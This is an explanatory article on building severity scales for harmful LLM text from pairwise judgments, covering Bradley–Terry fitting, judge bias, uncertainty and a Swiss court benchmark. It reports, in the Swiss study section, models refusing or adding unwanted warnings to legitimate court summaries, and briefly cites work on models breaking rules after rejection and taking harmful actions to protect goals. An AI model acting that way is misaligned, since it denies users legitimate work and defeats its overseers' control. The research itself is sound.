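# Severity scales for harmful text built from relative judgments: calibration, thresholds and what a tail estimate can show

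## What a severity score for text measures

A severity scale for harmful text gives each text a number for how bad it is on a stated dimension, such as how much it would upset its reader. People who test language models want such a scale because a count of bad outputs doesn't show how bad each one is. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 messages from people waiting for a medical result, and each gives 20 bad answers. The first model's bad answers brusquely tell the person to stop fretting. The second model's bad answers describe, in unrequested detail, how the person might die. Both models fail 2% of the time, but most people would probably consider the second less safe.

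A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each one at random according to a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts, each called a sampled output. A judge, either a person or another language model, rates the output or compares it with others. Evaluators also set a token cap, a maximum length at which generation stops, even mid-sentence.

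Severity is how bad a text is, and frequency is how often texts that bad turn up. The two can move in opposite directions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave two of the company's models 620 prompts related to biological risks and had a third model grade how harmful the unsafe answers were. It graded 42.7% of the unsafe answers from the older model, o3, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. In a separate experiment on two closely matched models, the newer training method produced slightly more failures on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but the extra failures were probably milder.

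Percentages like 14.7% are shares of the bad outputs alone, so an evaluator has to multiply them by the failure rate to learn how often severe outputs occur:

P(severe) = P(bad) × P(severe | bad)

If a model produces 40 bad outputs in 1,000 and 15% of them are severe, it produces 6 severe outputs. A model with only 20 bad outputs in 1,000, 45% of them severe, produces 9. These are rates under test conditions. Estimating prevalence, which is how common such outputs are in real use, requires other data.

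### Confidence and harm

Many moderation tools return a number between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation, each score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in a category, though such scores are easy to mistake for severity. The documentation's example, a frame from a war film, scores 0.86 for violence, which means the classifier is fairly sure the picture contains violence. A picture of a single slap could score higher if the slap were easier to recognise.

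The Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, works on a similar footing. According to *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a score of 0.8 means that roughly 80% of users would call the text toxic. That is a measure of agreement. A plain insult that everybody recognises might get 0.95, while a veiled and much crueller remark gets 0.5 because half of its readers miss the point. (Perspective also has a "severe toxicity" score. Severity has then moved into the definition of the category, but the number presumably still tracks how many people would apply the label.)

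Microsoft's *Harm categories* documentation describes something closer to a severity score, a level from 0 to 7 meant to reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, but those consequences depend on who is reading. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from three language models and had a fourth rate its safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then with a description of a particular one. The advice was identical in both conditions, but for highly vulnerable users the rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The team had not validated the judge against human experts on any scale, and they put more trust in the direction of the effect than in its size. They measured the judge's risk ratings and did not observe harm to any user.

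The effect of a text also depends on its reader. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) gives the example of posts about babies and pregnancy, which are harmless to most people but acutely painful to some who have lost a pregnancy. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who consulted language models, patients' reactions varied with their state of health, and one complained that an answer "made my condition sound so serious". A score assigned to the text alone cannot capture this variation, so an evaluator can at best state which reader the judge should have in mind.

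Severity also differs from risk, which includes how likely the harm is. The four-level scale that Yuan and colleagues used combines severity with likelihood. An answer is in the top level if its worst-case harm is high, or if harm of at least moderate severity is very likely. So a moderately harmful text that someone will almost certainly act on can share a level with a catastrophic one that hardly anyone could use. That may be sensible for deciding what to fix first, but readers cannot tell from the levels how bad the worst texts are.

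A severity score may help predict harm, though it does not measure it. Ehud Reiter seems right to argue, in *I want a benchmark for emotional upset*, that the only rigorous way to evaluate real-world impact is to measure it directly, but that a benchmark recording the number and severity of mistakes can have some power to predict it. A study has to establish how much predictive power a score has for each kind of harm.

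### Two senses of "distressing text"

A severity score for text can measure how likely the text is to distress its reader, or how much distress the text expresses. Someone whose cat has been missing for a month asks a chatbot about its chances and reads, "Cats gone that long seldom come home." The reply is calm but may well upset the owner. A chatbot that writes, "I have got this sum wrong four times and I feel hopeless about it," is expressing distress, but the reader may be untroubled or even amused.

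Research on emotion in language has for years distinguished the emotion a writer expresses from the emotion a reader feels. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had people rate about 10,000 English sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. They give the example of a report that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final, which is neutral for the journalist but not for supporters. Ratings of the reader's emotion were further from neutral than ratings of the writer's. Individual raters' scores also correlated slightly better with the group average (a mean of 0.63, against 0.61 for the writer's emotion), though their errors in scale points were larger. Work on literary fiction such as *LitArc-Bench* (2026) still separates the feeling a text represents from the feeling it evokes.

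Some studies of language models consider how text affects the reader, and others consider what it expresses. Reiter considers the reader, and one of his examples is a model that advised a person living with cancer, who was ill but not dying, to "get their affairs in order". In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) scored expression. They gave models tasks, many of them impossible, rejected every answer, and had a judge rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 27B reached 5 or above, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

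A severity score describes a model's text and does not establish what is going on inside the model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, after repeated rejection, the frustration a judge saw in a model's text and the indicators researchers read from its internal states did not change together. The internal indicators predicted whether the model would go on to break rules, but the judge's score did not.

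### Order, gaps and ratios

Which arithmetic makes sense for a text's severity score depends on the type of scale. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the usual classification of scale types in 1946.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the levels carries information. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. An evaluator can rank texts or report the share at level 4 and above, but averages are unsafe because they depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose one model's three outputs sit at levels 1, 1 and 5, and another's at 3, 3 and 3. The averages are 2.3 and 3, so the second model looks worse. Relabeling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preserves their order but changes the averages to 6 and 4, so the first model looks worse.

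The doubling is invented, but something like it may be closer to the truth than equal steps. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially as the content became worse, but the content people ranked among the most severe varied considerably between countries.

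On an interval scale, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in the thing measured. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so replacing every score *s* with *as* + *b* (for any positive *a*) doesn't change what the scores mean. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The gap from 10 to 20 degrees equals the gap from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, such as weight, which has a true zero.

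Scales that researchers fit to comparisons are normally interval scales. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017), whose examples mostly concern image quality, explains that counting how often each item wins gives only an order, while fitting a statistical model to the choices also gives distances. The zero is still arbitrary. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which fits a scale to judgments about harmful actions, notes that adding a constant to every score leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. For example, three texts with scores of −1, 0 and 2 could equally have scores of 2, 3 and 5, and the second gap would still be twice the first. Because the zero is arbitrary, the scores can't show that one text is twice as severe as another.

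The share of outputs above a threshold depends only on how the outputs and the threshold are ordered. Relabelling the scores doesn't change which outputs are above the threshold, as long as the relabelling preserves order and is applied to the threshold too. It can change the average severity, because the average depends on the scores' values.

### The weaknesses of absolute ratings

Severity numbers usually come from absolute ratings, in which a judge assigns a level to each text on its own. A typical example is the harm rubric in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which has five levels for an assistant's answer to a harmful request. A level 1 answer declines or redirects, and a level 4 answer contains clearly harmful content but does not fully give the user what they wanted. Ratings like these take little effort to produce and are easy for anyone to understand, but they have some well-known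 faults.

Judges use the same scale differently. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that even after careful training, the scale can vary substantially between people, or within one person on different days. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that language models also differ. It had 12 models mark the same 977 Portuguese essays, with a maximum mark of 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. (Researchers on marking call a judge's harshness "severity", which is different from how bad a text is.) All 12 correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who used this correlation, the most common check on a judge, would have missed the problem. If an evaluator counts every text that scores above a fixed number, the choice of judge can determine the result.

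Ratings also crowd onto a few values. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) studied ratings of general answer quality. Two judge models gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers marked as rejected in a preference dataset, and ties were frequent. In other cases, ratings crowd towards the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), Zhang, Elluri and colleagues asked models to score patients' clock drawings, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to score a 0 as 1 and a 5 as 4. GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score 92% of the time, but its errors fell disproportionately at the ends of the scale, where they matter most to a clinician. Showing it five example drawings for each level did not fix this. Using a scale with more levels may not help either, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*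 (2026) reports that models agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5.

Judges' standards can also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can also vote that both are bad. They kept only models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters grew harsher over time, but choices of the better answer showed no trend in 2024. These votes were about quality, so they don't show whether people who read disturbing text for weeks become harsher or more hardened. Either change would make a fixed threshold unreliable. Scores from language-model judges also shift when their makers replace the models. A change of version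 moved Sunkavalli's essay marks by as much as 133 points, and OpenAI warns that policies which rely on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the classifier.

For anyone interested in the worst outputs, the most serious fault is probably the shortage of levels at the top. Once a judge has given one text 10 out of 10, a far worse text can only get 10 too. Coarser scales lose more. Microsoft, for example, offers a trimmed version of its eight-level scale in which 6 and 7 both become 6. If perceived severity does grow exponentially, the top level may cover a wider range of severity than all the levels below it combined.

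### From comparisons to a reported rate

The alternative, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes for political and social texts, is to show the judge two texts and ask which is the more extreme. An evaluator who starts from such relative judgments and wants to end with a rate of severe outputs has to do the following, in this order:

1. State the dimension of severity and the reader the judge should have in mind.
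2. Sample outputs from the target model (the model under test), and record the prompts, settings and token cap.
3. Choose anchors, reference texts with a fixed place on the scale.
4. Collect relative judgments among the outputs and anchors.
5. Fit a severity score to each text.
6. Calibrate the scores against something outside the scale.
7. Set the threshold at which an output counts as severe.
8. Decide how to count refusals, outputs that hit the token cap, and outputs the judge declined to assess.
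9. Calculate the tail rate, the share of outputs at or above the threshold, with its uncertainty.
10. Report the rate together with the test conditions that produced it.

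## How comparisons become severity scores

Researchers have built severity scales from comparisons for almost a century. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone measured how serious 266 University of Chicago students considered 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students went through all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious offence in each, guessing if they had to. Thurstone inferred the distance between two offences from how much the judges disagreed. If 90% of judges consider one offence worse than the other, the two are far apart on the scale, and if only 55% do, they are close together. The same reasoning works for two chatbot replies.

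### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn such proportions into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 for ranking players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each text *i* a severity score s_i and assumes that

P(i judged more severe than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If they are equal, the judge picks each text half the time. A difference of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring text 73% of the time, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Rearranging the formula gives

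s_i − s_j = ln(P / (1 − P))

The odds of choosing *i* are P / (1 − P), so the difference in score is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If a judge picks *i* 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

An evaluator sees choices rather than probabilities and has to work backwards to the scores. Any proposed set of scores implies a probability for each choice the judge made. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the likelihood:

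L = product over all i and j of P(i judged more severe than j)^w_ij

Here w_ij is the number of times *i* won against *j*, meaning that the judge called *i* more severe. The fitted scores maximize L. At those scores, each text's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judgments are independent, and a language model's judgments can easily violate this assumption. A model that always gives its most likely answer will normally answer the same question the same way ten times, and those ten answers provide no more information than one. Evaluators can address this by using several judges or by reading off the probability that the judge assigns to each option. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" Bradley–Terry fit that uses these probabilities directly. If a judge gives *i* a probability of 0.8, it contributes 0.8 of a win to *i*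 and 0.2 to *j*.

Thurstone's own model makes a different assumption about the noise. A text strikes the judge as a little more or less severe on each occasion, varying around its true score according to a normal distribution, and the judge picks whichever text seems worse at that moment. The probability is then

P(i judged more severe than j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the perceived difference. The simplest version, known as Case V, uses the same spread for every pair.

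Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who use Thurstone's model, regard the choice between it and the Bradley–Terry model as a matter of preference. That seems right for moderate gaps, but the models give different distances for large ones. If one unit is the gap at which judges pick the worse text 75% of the time, a pair with 91% agreement is about 2 units apart in both models. A pair with 99% agreement is 4.2 units apart under Bradley–Terry and 3.4 under Thurstone. Anyone who reports how far the worst texts lie from the rest should therefore state which model produced the distances.

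### Three texts and thirty judgments

Suppose A, B and C are replies to someone waiting for a medical result. A is brusque, B quotes grim survival figures the person didn't ask for, and C describes how the person might die. Judges compare each pair ten times.

| Comparison | Wins out of 10 | Log-odds | Fitted difference | Wins the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 8 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 7.98 |
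| C over B | 7 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 6.98 |
| C over A | 9 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 9.02 |

If the model holds, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should equal the distance from A to C. The first two log-odds add up to 2.23, close to the 2.20 from the judges' direct comparisons of C and A. The first two rows imply that C should beat A 90.3% of the time, and it actually did so 90% of the time.

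The fit reconciles the small mismatch. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, sets out Zermelo's procedure, which works with strengths, π = exp(s), instead of scores. Every text starts with a strength of 1, and each round replaces the strengths by

new π_i = (wins of i) / (sum over j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j))

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. A has 3 wins, B has 11 and C has 16. In the first round every denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so the strengths become 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6. With A's score set to 0, that puts B at 1.30 and C at 1.67. The second round gives 1.43 and 2.00, and the scores eventually settle at 1.38 and 2.22.

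*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that Zermelo's procedure is sure to converge but can be slow. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranged the equation behind it to reach the same scores sooner. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Newman's version took 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's.

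With so few texts, an evaluator could count wins. Win counts become unfair when texts are not all compared with the same others, because a mild text can win often if it is compared only with milder ones. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which win rates and Bradley–Terry performed almost identically when judges compared every pair, but Bradley–Terry did slightly but consistently better when they compared only some pairs.

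### When the distances don't add up

If C had beaten A only 4 times out of 10, with the other results unchanged, the judges would have ranked B above A, C above B, and A above C. The procedure would still produce scores, with B and C equal and A 0.41 lower. These scores predict 6, 5 and 6 wins for the three rows of the table, whereas the judges gave 8, 7 and 4. Someone who saw only the scores would not know that the judges' rankings form a cycle.

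Evaluators should compare the proportions the scale predicts with the observed ones, as Thurstone did. From the scale and each offence's estimated spread, he calculated that 83% of the students would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. A few of his other predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

A mismatch can arise by chance, but one as large as in this altered example would do so only a few times in a hundred. It can also arise because severity has more than one aspect. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different aspect dominates each comparison. A judge might weigh cruelty of tone when comparing two replies and frightening detail when comparing two others. Collecting more such judgments will not help, because no single score per text can represent them.

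Language models can also be swayed by which text comes first. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models judge which of two answers better followed an instruction. For each set of three answers, they used the log-odds of two pairs to predict the third. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in 4% to 8% of triples, depending on how similar the answering models were, compared with 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Position bias was a major cause but not the only one. For the stronger judge, showing each pair in both orders worked better than choosing the order at random. *Who can we trust?* also evens out the judge's probabilities across the two orders before fitting any scores. Another option is to estimate the advantage of coming first with the adjustment Hunter describes for home teams in sport.

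Some inconsistency is harmless. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) point out that if two texts have nearly the same score, the scoring model predicts that the judge will often reverse its verdict. A reversal on a pair with very different scores is much stronger evidence of a faulty judge. Brocai and Becker had six language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, then checked the resulting rankings against human ones. Consistency on far-apart pairs correlated strongly with an accurate ranking (0.90) and consistency on close pairs weakly (0.25), though these figures rest on only 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on just 22% of the readability pairs when the order of the texts changed, yet its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

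None of those texts were harmful, but the argument is mathematical, so it should carry over to severity. An evaluator choosing a judge should first test it on pairs that people consider clearly different. But close pairs matter more for a tail rate than for a ranking, because a small difference near the threshold decides whether a text counts as severe.

### Linking the texts, and texts that never lose

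The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so the evaluator has to choose one. The worked example sets A to 0. Newman sets the average to 0 instead, so a text's strength is its odds of beating an average text. That choice would put A at −1.20, B at 0.18 and C at 1.02.

The distances between scores are meaningful only if the comparisons link all the texts. Suppose an evaluator compares each of two models' outputs only with other outputs from the same model. The scores would fit the data equally well if every score for one model were raised by 5, so they cannot show which model's outputs are worse. Anchors that appear in both sets of comparisons can link them.

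Even when texts are compared across groups, the scores never settle if one group wins every time, because raising that group's scores always improves the fit. The model has a unique set of finite scores if and only if, however the texts are divided into two groups, each group contains a text that has beaten some text in the other. Hunter gives this condition, which is due to Lester Ford. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses it as a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to follow the arrows from any text to any other.

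A single text that wins every comparison breaks the condition, and its fitted score is infinite. This problem is common in severity studies because the worst texts rarely lose. Trynes (1993) had 78 people in New Zealand compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis use. So many pairs had proportions at the limits of the scale that the analysis needed a special method for incomplete data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure, based on the same kind of network, for analysing the results even when some scores don't exist.

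The other solution is regularisation, which adds a mild assumption that keeps the scores finite. Newman's version gives every text two fictitious comparisons with an average text, one won and one lost. Suppose a text beats an average text, whose score is fixed at 0, in all ten of their comparisons. With the fictitious results it has 11 wins and 1 loss, so its score is ln 11, or 2.4. If it had won 100 out of 100, its score would be ln 101, or 4.6. The text is no more harmful in the second case; it has only been compared more often. An unbeaten text's score therefore depends partly on the assumption and the amount of data, so evaluators should flag such texts in their reports.

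In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, keeping unanimous pairs without regularisation made the estimated distances between items too large, while removing those pairs made the distances too small. They reduced the error by adding an assumption about how far apart two items are likely to be.

### Ties

Judges sometimes find two texts equally severe. The simplest treatment, which the Elo system for rating chess players also uses, is to give each text half a win. Roger Davidson's extension of the model, which both Hunter and Newman describe, gives ties a probability of their own. The chances that *i* wins, that *j* wins and that they tie are in the proportions

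π_i : π_j : θ√(π_i π_j)

where θ reflects how readily the judge declares a tie. Ties are then likeliest between texts of equal severity and become rare as the gap grows. A model by Rao and Kupper assumes instead that judges declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below some threshold.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering ties unless the analysis models them. In their simulations, splitting each tie into two half-wins narrowed the confidence intervals but made the distances too small, and the extra error outweighed the gain. Thurstone's instruction to guess avoids this problem.

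### Why the worst texts are the hardest to place

Each fitted score has a standard error, which indicates how much the score might change if the evaluator collected the same amount of data again. In the worked example, with A fixed at 0, the standard errors are 0.67 for B and 0.75 for C, so the 95% confidence interval for C is wide, from about 0.8 to 3.7.

To tell whether C is worse than B, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference. B and C are both measured as distances from A, so their errors are partly shared, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance: 0.448 + 0.556 − 2 × 0.315 = 0.374. The standard error is the square root, 0.61. The difference of 0.84 therefore has an interval from about −0.4 to 2.0, so thirty judgments are too few to show which reply is more severe. With a hundred judgments per pair in the same proportions,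 the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.2.

Standard errors also depend on where the evaluator puts the zero. With the average fixed at 0, they are 0.43 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.40 for C. The text in the middle is the most precisely placed, as is usually the case. If the judge picks one text over the other with probability *p*, the information a judgment gives about the gap between them is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one text wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. An evaluator would therefore need about 25 judgments of a 99% pair to learn as much about its gap as one judgment of an even pair provides.

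The most severe texts in a sample beat almost everything, so most of their comparisons reveal little about how severe they are. A text may also get the highest score by luck. Thurstone's scale put rape above homicide, for example, although 56% of the students who compared the two directly had called homicide more serious. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be due to unreliable data. In their simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that confidence intervals widen with distance from the reference point, partly because errors add up along the chain of comparisons. They warn that scaling becomes especially unreliable when two items are so far apart that more than 91% of people agree on their order. Measuring the tail requires many comparisons between severe texts, including some texts worse than any the target model is likely to produce.

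Hunter notes that the standard errors don't estimate the true spread of the scores, since there is always some chance that a text wins every comparison and its score becomes infinite. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a random sample of judges, allowing repeats, and refits the scores, then repeats this hundreds of times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range also reflects disagreement between judges. An ordinary fit treats all comparisons as equally reliable, but *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that when several language models act as judges, differences in their reliability affect both the ranking and its uncertainty.

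### Choosing which pairs to compare

N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 outputs form 499,500. Comparisons between texts of similar severity are the most informative, so choosing each new pair based on the results so far can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020), for example, describes a method that picks the comparisons expected to change the estimated scale the most.

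Adaptive pairing is risky because it chooses pairs using earlier results, including lucky ones. *Investigating the reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* showed by simulation that it can produce reliability figures above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even from random data. This probably happens because early luck persists. Suppose a judge chooses by tossing a coin. Some texts win their first few comparisons by luck, and the scheme then pairs them with other lucky texts. They win only about half of these comparisons, but they still score highly because their opponents have high scores.

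*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive schemes can greatly increase the bias in the scores. It also reports that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative marking in education, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of inflated reliability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) presents a version of the model intended to guarantee that scores converge under adaptive selection. Until such methods are well tested, a sensible precaution is to set aside some randomly chosen pairs and check how well the fitted scores predict the judgments on them.

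### Best-worst scaling

Judges can also compare more than two texts at a time. In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the most and least severe. If the judge picks P as the most severe of P, Q, R and S, and S as the least, then P is more severe than the other three, and Q and R are both more severe than S. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except Q and R.

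Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used this method on 7,097 tweets to score how intensely the writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness. (This is expressed emotion and not the effect on the reader.) For N tweets they made 2N sets of four at random, arranged so that each tweet appeared in eight sets and no two tweets met more than once. Three people judged each set, which gave 24 judgments per tweet. They scored each tweet by simple counting:

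score = % of times chosen as most intense − % of times chosen as least intense

A tweet that people chose as the most intense in 15 of its 24 judgments and as the least intense in 1 would score 62.5 − 4.2, or about 58. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez then rescaled the scores from a range of −100 to 100 to a range of 0 to 1, which makes this tweet's score 0.79.

The counting score is easy to compute and always finite, but like a rating scale it has a ceiling, in this case 100. It also depends on the other texts in the sets, so a moderately bad text will look severe if the others are mild. An evaluator can instead fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise results implied by each answer. However, the five results from one set are not independent, so the usual standard errors would be too small.

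### A severity ranking of Swiss court rulings

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the whole procedure in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, but the models sometimes refuse to process descriptions of violent or sexual crimes, or add unwanted warnings. To measure this, the team needed disturbing but legitimate texts, so they searched more than 15,000 criminal-law rulings for paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. The search produced 648 extracts.

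Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Large) then judged which of two extracts described more severe harm. Their instructions listed five criteria in order of weight, from how explicit and graphic the harm was to how many victims there were and how severely they were affected. The team scored the extracts' content and did not measure readers' distress. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and abstained if its two answers conflicted. The team scheduled roughly 12 comparisons per extract, probably about 3,900 of the 209,628 possible pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins, losses and ties.

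The judges' rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.73. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.73 means agreement on roughly 87 pairs in 100. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but weaker evidence that it is right, because all three judges followed the same criteria and may share biases, and the team did not check them against human experts. The judges also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each extract, so a longer one could be worse than its score suggests.

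The team kept the 100 highest-ranked extracts. They justified the cut by plotting each extract's rank against how often models refused to summarise it or added a warning. These reactions were concentrated near the top and rare beyond about the hundredth place, so the cut kept nearly all the useful cases. This is a reasonable way to build a test of refusals, but it lets models' behaviour influence the selection, which the team had tried to prevent by selecting on severity.

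The cut doesn't show that the 100th extract is severe and the 101st is not. Even if an extract's 12 comparisons were all against evenly matched extracts with known scores, one judge's verdicts would leave a standard error of 0.58, so neighbours in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order. A cut by rank also selects the same number of texts however severe they are, so the same procedure would have returned a top 100 from 648 extracts about shoplifting.

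## Whether comparisons measure severity better than ratings

Rating the 648 extracts one at a time would have required each of the Swiss team's judges to answer 648 questions. Comparing them in pairs, in both orders, probably required about 7,800 per judge. The extra work is only worthwhile if it produces better scores. There is good evidence that it does when people are the judges, but the evidence for language models is mixed.

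### People as judges

The usual evidence for human judges comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, so the experiment measured sentiment, not severity. In one version, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms by best-worst scaling. Both versions used about 64,000 answers.

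To test reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the answers into two random halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the answers required for ratings to do so. The gap in correlation was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Chatbot replies are full of qualifications, so they may resemble these phrases more than they resemble single words.

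Ratings did worse partly because workers were inconsistent. In the experiment, each of 180 terms was shown to the same worker twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, and 37% of the second ratings differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average. Ratings differed more often when the gap was longer.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected equal numbers of answers for the two methods, but choosing two terms out of four presumably takes more effort than rating one. Repeatable scores can also be wrong if everyone misunderstands the question in the same way. The rankings from comparisons and ratings correlated at 0.85 with three answers per term and at 0.93 with all the data, so a large study might reach similar conclusions with either method.

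### Language models as judges

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* compared the methods using language models as judges. The models judged 334 survey answers for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. The reference scores came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's comparisons of the same texts.

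Plain ratings from 1 to 9 did worst, because the models kept returning to a few favourite numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons did better, but so did a simple repair to the ratings, which averages the levels using the probability that the judge assigns to each:

score = sum over k of k × P(k) / sum over k of P(k)

If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to level 6, 0.3 to level 7 and 0.1 to level 8, its plain rating is 6 and its weighted rating is 6.5. The team also trained smaller models on the human comparisons to score each text directly. The table shows three of the results. The first number is the rank correlation with the human scores, and the number in brackets is the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

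| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, comparisons | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, weighted ratings | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa, a small model trained on 2,000 human comparisons | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |

Weighted ratings ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did, even though the reference scores came from comparisons and so should, if anything, have favoured that method. However, comparisons had the smaller error on two of the three datasets. Weighted ratings are therefore enough for an evaluator who only needs a ranking, but there is more reason to use comparisons when estimating how far apart two texts are.

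Weighting can also be impractical because companies that sell access to their models often hide most of the probabilities. When the team tried GPT-4o, the probability of at least one of the nine levels was typically missing for more than 90% of the texts. Weighting also does little when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one level, and Llama's weighted scores for the advertisements were almost as bunched as its plain ones. The team warned that its findings might not extend to other subjects, such as the anxiety users express in their messages.

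More recent models rate harmful text fairly well on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared the results with the average of 15 human ratings per sentence. Across prompts and scales, the models' averages were typically within 0.16 points of the human average on a scale of 1 to 7. The models were less accurate on individual sentences, with an average error of over half a point in 83% of the set-ups. Changing only the scale could move the average by up to 0.93 points. This was mainly due to a scale from −3 to 3, probably because the models took zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".

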